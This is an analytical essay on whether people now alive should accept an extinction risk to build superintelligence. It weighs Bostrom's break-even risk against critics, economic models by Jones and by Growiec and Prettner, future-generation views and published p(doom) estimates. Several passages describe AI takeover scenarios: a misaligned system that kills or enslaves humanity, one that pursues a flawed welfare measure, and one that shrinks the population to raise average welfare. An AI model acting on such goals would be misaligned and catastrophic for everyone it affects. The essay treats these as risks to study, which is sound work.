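To allow for this, he makes the value of *x* years proportional to *x* raised to the power 1 − *γ*, where *γ* measures how quickly extra years lose their value. Based on studies in health economics, he uses 0.26 as a middle value for *γ*, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high values. At 0.26, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 93 percent. When success adds only 20 years, the break-even risk falls from 33 to 26 percent.

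Impatience makes a bigger difference. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is, even if they are sure to live to see it. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5 percent of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the break-even risk to 44 percent.

| How people value extra years | Break-even risk |
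|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 97% |
| Extra years count for less and less (*γ* = 0.26) | 93% |
| Later years count for less (3 percent a year) | 44% |
| Both | 35% |
| Both, but life after success is twice as good | 61% |

Bostrom gives only the first of these figures, but the others follow from his formulas and agree with his tables. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would choose to build superintelligence in every row, while someone who puts it at 95 percent would do so only in the first. At 50 percent, the choice depends on how much she values distant years, which AI research cannot determine.

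The last row also depends on how much better life would be. A study that Bostrom cites for a different purpose suggests that "twice as good" is a bigger claim than it sounds. More than two-thirds of the participants, who were hospital patients aged 80 and over, would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. For those two-thirds, a year in excellent health is at most about 9 percent better than a year as they are. A world with a benign superintelligence might offer much more than health, though.

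Even a *γ* of 0.26 describes rather bold people. If later years count in full, someone with that attitude would accept up to a 40 percent chance of dying today to double her remaining life. For someone who would accept at most 10 percent, the same kind of curve gives a break-even risk of about 42 percent for superintelligence, since 1,400 years is a little over five doublings of 40. For someone who would accept at most 1 percent, the break-even risk is 5 percent. Studies in health economics suggest that people are bolder than this, but those studies presumably concerned lives of ordinary length, and nobody has had to make a choice about living for 1,400 years.

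Bostrom writes on his website that life expectancy is clearly higher if people develop superintelligence reasonably soon, even on very pessimistic assumptions about the danger. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he writes "plausible" instead of "clear". The arithmetic is right given the model's assumptions about life expectancy, but whether people would want to take the gamble is much less certain.

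### Surgery and Russian roulette

Hunt and Yampolskiy called their 2023 essay "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette". Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading because it suggests that people who decline to play are safe. He prefers the analogy of a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months. The daily chance of a fatal heart attack is small, but it adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health.

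He is right that everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and that the roulette comparison leaves this out. But his model distinguishes surgery from roulette only by the size of the gain. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills the player about 17 percent of the time. If a man with 40 years left could gain ten more by surviving one pull of the trigger, his break-even risk would be 20 percent, so under the simple model he should play, though most people would still call that Russian roulette.

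The surgery comparison fits some people better than others. It is close to literal for a 90-year-old woman with a failing heart. But a healthy ten-year-old girl is dying only in the sense that everyone is, and few surgeons would offer her an operation with even a 5 percent death rate to prevent the diseases of old age. A heart surgeon also knows how often the operation has killed people, and no such record exists for superintelligence because nobody has ever launched one. Unlike a failed operation, a failed launch could also kill the patient's children.

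### Who agrees to the operation

Unlike a patient, who decides for himself, a company or government that launched superintelligence would decide for eight billion people, including those who would refuse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and Häggström concedes that unanimity may be too much to ask. He would still require at least a solid majority of the world's population.

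Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on LessWrong, writing that the paper ignores the patient's own preferences and leaves the decision about surgery to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyze the trade-offs to inform it. He added that the process that settles the outcome for AI will probably be neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know how the options affect different interests no matter who chooses.

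This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone permission to act on the result, just as a surgeon who concludes that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent.

Majority consent is a compromise too. If 60 percent of people voted to launch, the other 40 percent would face a risk of death that they had rejected, and in medicine, a patient's neighbors cannot outvote him. A ban also binds dying people who would gladly take the risk. LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether the two cases are comparable. One said that delayed medical progress is a forgone benefit and not a harm, since nobody can sue a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure. Another replied that a man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a government that stops willing developers is doing the same. That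 seems right for a drug that endangers only the people who take it, but most people would stop a surgeon whose operation endangered everyone else in the hospital.

Polls give some idea of what the public would accept. In the Future of Life Institute's US poll, 64 percent wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but the poll does not show how much risk they would accept. Someone who holds that view might accept a 1 percent chance of extinction if scientists were content with it, or might accept none. A pollster would have to describe both the longer life and the chance of death, and ask the person to weigh them, to find their break-even risk.

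Häggström guesses that if someone asked the average person what probability of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would outweigh the prospect of living to 1,000, the person would swear and ask what the pollster had been smoking, rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. If he is right, this would suggest either that people's break-even risk is extremely low or that they do not think about such things in terms of probabilities at all.

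### Sacrificing most people for the rest

The expected-value calculation has the uncomfortable implication that a launch certain to kill most people can be better than forgoing superintelligence. In a footnote, Bostrom says readers may take the risk to be the expected share of the population that dies at launch. One LessWrong commenter therefore compared a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody to one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, compared with 40 years without superintelligence, so under the simple model both launches are better than forgoing it.

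The commenter thought nearly everyone would be horrified by a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people. Yet the other launch is worse for anyone who cares even slightly whether humanity continues, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children. The commenter argued that if even the less bad launch is horrifying, people should reject both.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out factors that his later models include, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance still leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live, which matters to those who care about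 equal outcomes.

The reply about acceptability is correct within the simple model, but it fits awkwardly with the claim in the paper's abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Many people believe in something like the distinction between killing people and allowing progress, but it is not part of an expected-value calculation, and anyone who relies on it has conceded that the calculation alone cannot settle the matter. The distinction also may not favor building, because launching a superintelligence is itself an action.

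### Children and the survival of humanity

Kulveit's main objection was that the paper replaces what people want with a count of quality-adjusted life years. He wrote that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier launch for hers. He told Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people who use a technology already don't understand it.

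Concern for relatives' lifespans has little effect on the break-even risk, because the relatives would also gain centuries from a successful launch. Even for a child with 70 years left, the break-even risk is 95 percent. Caring whether humanity continues is different, because everyone who cares about it would lose something in a failed launch that a longer life does not replace.

Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of her own life. Forgoing superintelligence is then worth 1,440 years to her and a successful launch 2,800, so her break-even risk is about 49 percent. If she values humanity's survival at 10,000 years instead, her break-even risk is 12 percent. These are the preferences of a person alive today, so a person-affecting view can include them if it counts what people want as well as how long and how well they live. Bostrom thinks a preference for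 the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not carried out.

LessWrong commenters disagreed about how strong the preference is in practice. One doubted that it could outweigh people's interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. As a test, another commenter imagined everyone in the world becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. The commenter argued that a politician asked about this would surely call it a catastrophe, although nobody would die early.

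Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their existing citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far less on nuclear waste than on amenities for the present population. This is probably true, but the infertility example requires much less than equal weight. A person can care far more about the living than about the unborn and still think it would be terrible for humanity to end.

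Even modest concern for later generations can change the result. A commenter reran one of Bostrom's timing models, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, and every launch date became at least four years later.

### Surviving under a hostile system

Bostrom's break-even risk covers only extinction, not the permanent loss of human control. He notes that people could tolerate an even higher probability of a *misaligned* superintelligence, perhaps as high as 100 percent, because it might not kill everyone. If such a system had a 50 percent chance of sparing humanity, and survivors lived as long and as well as they would under an aligned one, life expectancy would be 700 years even if misalignment were certain.

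The result depends mostly on that assumption about the survivors. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it argued that the analysis neglects outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude, and that these are typical of near misses, in which developers almost succeed in aligning the system. The commenter worried most that powerful people would align a superintelligence with themselves and use it to dominate everybody else forever. Another commenter replied that servitude has no economic purpose once machines do everything better than people. In cousin_it's view, the powerful would want it anyway, because they enjoy being dominant.

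Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but they can lower the threshold a great deal. Suppose people live for 1,400 years after a failed launch, and each year is as bad as a year after success would be good. Building has a higher expected value than forgoing only if the chance of failure is below about 49 percent. If each year is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9 percent. Loss of control therefore raises the acceptable risk if the system treats the people it spares fairly well, and lowers it if their lives are worse than death.

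Some readers thought Bostrom had deliberately left out such outcomes, along with the other exotic topics he sets aside, such as simulations and aliens. One of them objected that fates worse than death are hardly exotic, since they happen to people every day.

### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

An average also hides disagreements between people who stand to gain different amounts. If superintelligence cures ageing, nearly everyone's break-even risk is above 90 percent on the simple count of years. But if it adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 80 percent for a woman with 5 years left and 22 percent for a girl with 70 years left. At a risk of 50 percent, only the woman would want to build it.

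Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors developing superintelligence sooner. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower. Their youth is therefore not a reason for them to prefer more delay.

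He also considers whether living longer makes someone better off and, if so, whether to count years lived so far or total lifespan. If years lived so far count, the old are better off, and priority for the worse off would favor the young, who have more time to wait. He rejects this measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time so far. If total lifespan counts instead, their claims are equal. In rich countries, the people with the shortest expected total lifespans are now about 80, so priority for the worse off would again favor speed.

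The argument for speed identifies the worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. Identifying them by how they might actually end up could lead to the opposite conclusion. If a launch kills everyone, a girl who dies at five has had a far shorter life than the 80-year-olds who die with her, and a shorter life than most people have in a world without superintelligence. Giving priority to the people who fare worst in each outcome gives her death more weight, which supports caution. Bostrom's version has some appeal as an account of whose needs are most urgent now, but it makes a failed launch look less bad for the people who would lose the most.

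It also assumes that the benefits would reach the poor. A sick man in a poor country has a strong interest in an early launch if the cure will reach him in time, but a much weaker one if it won't.

### A full cup

Bostrom examines what he calls the "full cup" view, which would favor a considerably later launch. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer brings little further benefit. Suppose that a man of 30 can expect to live 36 of the 40 years that would take him to 70. Success could add at most four years that count, so unless it also improved his life, his break-even risk would be only 10 percent. A woman of 80 would have no such years to gain or lose. The young would bear nearly all of the risk, and they would also have priority because they have not yet had their 70 years.

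Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If medicine restored people's health and their friends lived on with them, he sees no reason why another year should lose its value because someone had already lived for 70. The study of hospital patients supports him to some extent. The patients were well past 70, and most were unwilling to trade away much of their time. Those still alive a year later were willing to trade even less.

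This is good evidence that 70 is too low a limit, but it is little evidence about the 900th year of life. It also does not address the related view, held by some ethicists, that everyone has a fair claim to a normal lifespan and that people who have not had one should come first. A person can accept that an 80-year-old's next year is as valuable to him as anyone else's is to them and still think it unfair to risk children's lives to provide it.

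Other people may not want the extra centuries. One commenter on LessWrong observed that societies give almost no priority to extreme longevity and often treat the wish for it as a neurosis of the very rich. People may lack interest because they picture more years of frailty, as Bostrom suspects, or because a very long life does not appeal to them even in good health. If the second reason is right, the case for building superintelligence has to rest on better lives and on cures for diseases that kill people early.

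### What follows for policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, a pause can backfire, and in his later models people can wait instead of choosing between now and never. His analysis also leaves out the impersonal view, which counts all possible future people. He leaves that for later work, which he told LessWrong readers "might never get done".

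Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He agrees that a decision about superintelligence has to weigh benefits as well as dangers. But he objects that readers will conclude that a leading expert on extinction favors a rapid launch, while Bostrom can tell critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the rest of the analysis.

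Kulveit made much the same prediction about how people would quote the paper, and Bostrom admitted it was plausible. Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. It might be one component of a more complex view, or one of several ethical theories that share the votes in a "moral parliament". Philosophers routinely work out what a single theory implies.

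Limiting the analysis to existing people is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the paper's title states the limit. But some of the paper's most memorable sentences omit it. The conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that the analogy depends on counting only people alive today. That condition matters a great deal. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from the impersonal view, even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

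## Expected value with economic growth and future generations

Bostrom's 97 percent threshold comes from counting the years that people now alive would live. This leaves out both how much richer they might become and everyone who has not been born yet.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a planner who acts for everybody and decides how many years to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. Each year also brings a small chance that everyone dies. To keep the algebra simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors stay at the new standard of living forever. The planner should run the AI until

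*v* = *g* / *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists commonly value an American life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes.

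If the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner keeps going until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the chance is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both percentages, but the answer depends heavily on which one is right.

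### Why the curvature of utility matters

The level of wealth at which people should stop depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as they get richer, which is called the curvature of utility. When the curvature is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare has an upper limit.

With a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction and a curvature of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent.

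Jones also works out a version in which all the danger comes at the moment the planner switches the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average.

| Curvature | Risk accepted for 10 percent growth | For unlimited consumption at once | For 10 percent growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
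| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figures for unlimited consumption are low because of the ceiling. On the scale that Jones uses, a year of life in America today is worth 6. With a curvature of 2, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year only one-sixth better. Risking a value of 6 to reach 7 makes sense only if the chance of losing everything is below one in seven, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling eventually, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent. With a curvature of exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and the planner would take any risk short of certain extinction.

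Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way. Halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of about 25 percent, whether the curvature is 2 or 3, and faster growth adds only a few percentage points. Unless the curvature is close to 1, nearly all of the economic case for taking a large risk comes from medical benefits. That case therefore depends on the questions about ageing and narrower tools that determine how much would be lost by forgoing superintelligence.

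Poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption benefits them more. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2 percent, and would accept a total risk of about 10 percent. This assumes that the growth raises her consumption.

### A more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study "transformative AI", which does every economically valuable task better than people. They think growth would explode only if people also let the AI make the important decisions, since waiting for human decisions would slow everything down.

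Their probability of catastrophe depends on four others: that such an AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned (*p*₃) and that, if its goals start out well, it cannot correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄). The total is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four are 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent.

In the good scenario, called cornucopia, the AI wants what is good for people and continues to want it. In the bad scenarios, the AI might not care about people at all. It might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as oxygen, or includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. It might let the side effects of rapid growth build up until they kill everyone. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to manage without it.

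In the main case, the curvature is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and future welfare loses 3 percent of its weight each year. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner builds the AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner never builds it. The highest immediate risk the planner accepts is 45 percent with a curvature of 1 and about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2.

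That last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's for the same curvature, mostly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on a year of life. They measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. Someone that far above subsistence gains almost nothing from more money, and in the main case a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and nothing else changed, the accepted risk would be about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. Jones's value is much closer to the one implied by people's choices to take dangerous jobs or buy safer cars, so 0.28 percent looks far too low for a planner who cares only about income and the chance of dying.

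People may fear extinction more than their everyday choices suggest. Growiec and Prettner point out that a person who dies can leave children behind, but not if everyone dies together. Jones's calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He grants that many people see a difference and that the acceptable risk would be lower if they are right.

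### Ten trillion lives a second

On the impersonal view, the difference is enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many future people there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, there would be room for 10²³ people at a time, and humanity would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second it delayed settling the supercluster. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives a second.

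Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to strongly favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could live among the stars for a billion years, it would lose 1 percent of that future by arriving 10 million years late and all of it by going extinct. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 10 million years. He sums up the utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!", where an existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

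The same rule can thus favor speed for people alive today and caution for future generations. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction if launched now and a 15 percent risk if launched in 50 years.

| | Launch now | Launch in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average years left for a person alive today | 1,120 | about 370 |
| Expected length of humanity's future | 800 million years | 850 million years |

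The first row uses the earlier figures of 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. At a constant death rate, only about 29 percent of the people alive today would survive the 50-year delay, so most would not benefit from the extra safety. In the second row, a safe launch is followed by a billion years of human history, so the delay makes almost no difference to the expected value.

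### Later or never

The impersonal view gives good reason to be patient about launching superintelligence, but whether it supports a permanent ban depends on what humanity could eventually do with other tools. If people could never reach the stars without superintelligence, forgoing it would leave 10 billion people on Earth instead of 10²³ across the supercluster. On this view, that would be nearly as bad as extinction, and the break-even risk would be within one part in ten trillion of certainty. If people could get there without it, but 10 million years later, the break-even risk would be about 1 percent.

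In Jones's model, the acceptable risk also depends on whether AI extends lives. If future welfare is barely discounted and AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because an almost endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, so the population permanently doubles. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

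These high figures depend on the assumption that people who forgo AI never get the longer lives. If ordinary medicine instead doubled lifespans a century after AI would have, and humanity lasted a million years, AI would add only a century of longer lives. The justifiable risk in the simpler example would then be only about 0.005 percent.

### Whether possible people count

Many people do not think a life that never begins is a loss, since nobody exists to suffer it. The person-affecting view reflects this, but it counts future people only if they will exist whatever anyone chooses, which excludes more of them than it may seem to. Bostrom notes that different policies would typically lead to different people being born, because a different sperm and egg make a different child. A ban on superintelligence would change when people meet and have children, so after a few generations hardly anyone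 would exist both with the ban and without it. Under a strict version of this view, a policy that made life miserable in 2300 would harm nobody living then.

Adding up everyone's welfare has unattractive results too, since it can favor a huge population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with excellent lives. Growiec and Prettner observe that averaging welfare is not a safe alternative, because an AI told to raise the average might try to reduce the population by anything from birth control to killing.

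Someone torn between these views could give future people some weight, but less than living people. Suppose that Earth will have a population of 10 billion for the next million years if humanity survives, and that the only benefit of superintelligence would be to lengthen the lives of people alive today.

| Weight of a year of a future person's life | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A thousandth of a living person's | 51% |
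| A hundredth | 10% |
| A tenth | 1% |
| The same | 0.1% |

Giving future people a weight of even one-hundredth lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 10 percent, even if humanity never settles other planets. But if superintelligence would also make those million years twice as good, the break-even risk at that weight would be about 53 percent. Caring about future people favors caution if they would do about as well without superintelligence, but much less so if they would permanently miss out on its benefits.

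### Discounting the distant future

Economists often discount the welfare of future people, as impatient people discount their own later years. At 1 percent a year, an endless future of constant welfare is worth only 100 years of the present. A year's delay loses 1 percent of that value, compared with a billionth in the billion-year example, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. This is still cautious, but much less so than the billion-year example, in which the same reduction in risk would justify waiting 10 million years.

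The trouble with discounting welfare is that it makes people count for less the later they live. At 1 percent a year, one death today outweighs 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Bostrom says utilitarians generally reject such discounting, though his conclusion can survive "some degree" of it.

A better reason for discounting is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the future. As Growiec and Prettner note, a constant yearly chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. They report that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with about ten percentage points of that from AI. The remaining six or seven points come to a little under 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would last about 1,200 years on average and would be very unlikely to survive the billion years in Bostrom's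 calculation.

If a safe superintelligence removed those other dangers, that would be a strong argument for building it. Suppose humanity would then last a million years instead of 1,200. Building it would be better than never building it, even at a 99.8 percent risk. Waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it lowered the danger from AI by at least about 0.09 percentage points, which is far more than a billionth but might still be achievable.

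But superintelligence could also make the other dangers worse. Growiec and Prettner mention new pathogens and nuclear escalation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse add the danger that whoever controls an aligned system uses it to seize power. People might also reduce the risk of nuclear war without superintelligence, which would make the gain from it smaller.

Growiec and Prettner think the danger from AI is far greater than the dangers it might remove. They say AI without guaranteed alignment would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to mere decades. That would follow if catastrophe were nearly certain, but a one-off risk of 10 percent would shorten the expected lifespan by only a tenth.

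### Estimates from 0.01 to 95 percent

Applying any of these thresholds requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe to compare it with. Growiec and Prettner have gathered such estimates, many from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
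| Metaculus, a forecasting site (March 2026, AI's share) | about 3% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% |
| The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | about 10–25% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5–50% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | about 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | 70% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% |

These numbers are not strictly comparable. Several come from remarks in interviews, and some cover only extinction while others may include the loss of human control. Most also seem to be estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe, but the decision depends on the chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligence. If someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe and a 50 percent chance that people build it, that implies a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if they do.

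Only very high or very low thresholds lead to the same verdict for everyone in the table. A person who counts only years of life for people now alive, and whose threshold is 97 percent, could build superintelligence at either LeCun's estimate of the risk or Yudkowsky's 95 percent, but not at 99 percent. With Growiec and Prettner's threshold of 0.001 percent, the planner would forgo superintelligence unless the risk was almost zero. Both verdicts depend on rather extreme assumptions about values. At Jones's threshold of 4.9 percent for fast growth, the forecasters and the company heads would reach opposite verdicts. If lifespans also doubled, the threshold would be 29 percent, and the company heads could accept the risk they estimate.

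When uncertainty is unresolvable, no test before building superintelligence would reveal whether LeCun or Yudkowsky is right, but people can still average their estimates. If a minister thinks LeCun is nine times as likely as Yudkowsky to be right, she should put the danger at about 9.5 percent, even though she thinks the chance is probably close to zero. That is above a threshold of 4.9 percent and far below one of 97 percent. To get below 4.9 percent, she would have to give Yudkowsky less than about one chance in 19 of being right, and no weighting of the two estimates reaches 97 percent. Because averaging moves her estimate toward the middle, her decision depends less on what she believes about AI and more on her values. But nobody can show that nine to one is the right weighting, so the average is no better founded than the estimates themselves.

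Spending more on safety is easier to defend across this range. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the cases he tries, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Growiec and Prettner find that with a curvature of 1, a 1 percent chance of immediate misalignment and a 1 percent chance of a later failure would justify giving up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. By comparison, they cite an estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

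Their 10 percent is the price of removing the danger completely, which no amount of research spending can guarantee. Jones allows for the chance that the money removes less of it. Both results require only a reasonable expectation that research makes the system less dangerous, not a demonstration that it has become safe. Someone who agreed with LeCun, or who thought research could not reduce the danger, would still see little point in spending the money.

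### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Hunt guessed that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI by one trillionth. If only people now alive count, that gain is worth less than a hundredth of a life. With 10²³ people at stake, it is worth 100 billion lives, so someone who maximizes expected value would let seven billion people die to get it.

The same arithmetic can support building superintelligence. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will never leave Earth without it, forgoing it also means an expected loss of 100 billion lives. Counting only people now alive does not entirely avoid the problem. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be overconfident to give them less than about a 1 percent chance of surviving to share in the settlement of space, and that 1 percent of an astronomical benefit may still be astronomical. Similarly, Jones's planner with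 a curvature of 1 accepts almost certain extinction for a small chance of unlimited consumption, a result Jones calls "unappealing".

With the lowest curvature and discount rate that Growiec and Prettner try, building superintelligence and forgoing it both have infinite expected value, so the planner cannot tell which is better.

One remedy is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones does by preferring a curvature above 1. This is plausible for one person's consumption, since a billionaire gains little from consuming more. It is harder to accept for populations, because once enough people exist, another billion happy lives would add almost no value. Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, but nobody has a good reason for choosing one minimum over another, and a factory owner could excuse almost any hazard by dividing it into steps whose individual risks fall below the minimum.

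When probabilities are this small, nobody can tell which choice they favor. A ban on superintelligence might raise or lower the chance of extinction through nuclear war by one in a trillion, and no evidence could show which. Bostrom's maxim is useless in such cases because following it requires knowing which option carries less risk. But most of the estimates in the table are far larger. For someone who puts the danger at 5 percent, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 400 million, even leaving the supercluster out of the calculation.

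## Waiting as a third option

Most of these calculations compare building superintelligence now with never building it, which leaves out the option of waiting and deciding later. A government that waits a year can still build superintelligence afterwards, but it cannot undo building an unsafe one.

### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the person making it knows more. A landowner who is unsure whether to cut down an old forest has a reason to wait, because cutting it down is irreversible and she could still do it next year.

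On the scale used earlier, a safe superintelligence is worth 100, forgoing it 10 and an unsafe one −1,000. If the chance that it is unsafe is 5 percent, building now has an expected value of 45. Suppose that research would reveal for certain whether superintelligence is safe. People could then build it only if it was safe, which has an expected value of 95.5. Finding out first therefore adds about 50, so they should wait for the answer if the delay would lose less value than that.

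If the unsafe outcome is worth 0 instead, building now has an expected value of 95, and waiting to find out whether superintelligence is safe adds only half a point. Waiting is valuable mainly to someone who thinks an unsafe one would be far worse than none.

Waiting is not perfectly reversible either. Deaths during the delay cannot be undone, and the delay may never end. Bostrom suggests that a society might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks each time he reaches the edge. This could happen even if nobody was being inconsistent, because each new group of people in charge may prefer to wait a few more decades if none of them is very old or very sick. He expects competition to prevent such procrastination unless a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

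### What waiting is for

The example assumes that research would provide the answer. If the uncertainty can never be resolved, waiting to find out would be pointless. Someone who believes that nobody can ever show superintelligence to be safe therefore needs another reason to prefer "later" to "now".

Waiting is a third option because research can lower the danger of superintelligence, even if nobody can show that it has. Suppose success is worth 100 points and a catastrophe loses 1,000. If several years of research cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 3 percent, the expected value of building would rise from 45 to 67 points. Waiting would then be worth 22 points, minus whatever is lost through the delay.

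The case for waiting requires only a reasonable expectation that research lowers the danger. Nobody can know that it does if nobody can measure the danger, but it would be rather surprising if none of the fixes researchers make to weaker systems helped with a stronger one. How much they would help is much harder to judge, and the best length of a delay depends on it.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's simplest timing model gives the launch date that maximizes the average life expectancy of people now alive:

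*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The symbols are:

- *t*\*, the best number of years to wait;
- *p*₀, the probability that a launch today would kill everyone;
- *r*, the rate at which safety research lowers that probability;
- *m*₀ and *m*₁, the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are still 1/40 (2.5 percent) and 1/1,400 (about 0.07 percent);
- ln, the natural logarithm.

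If the danger falls by a fraction *g* of its current level each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). For a fall of 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

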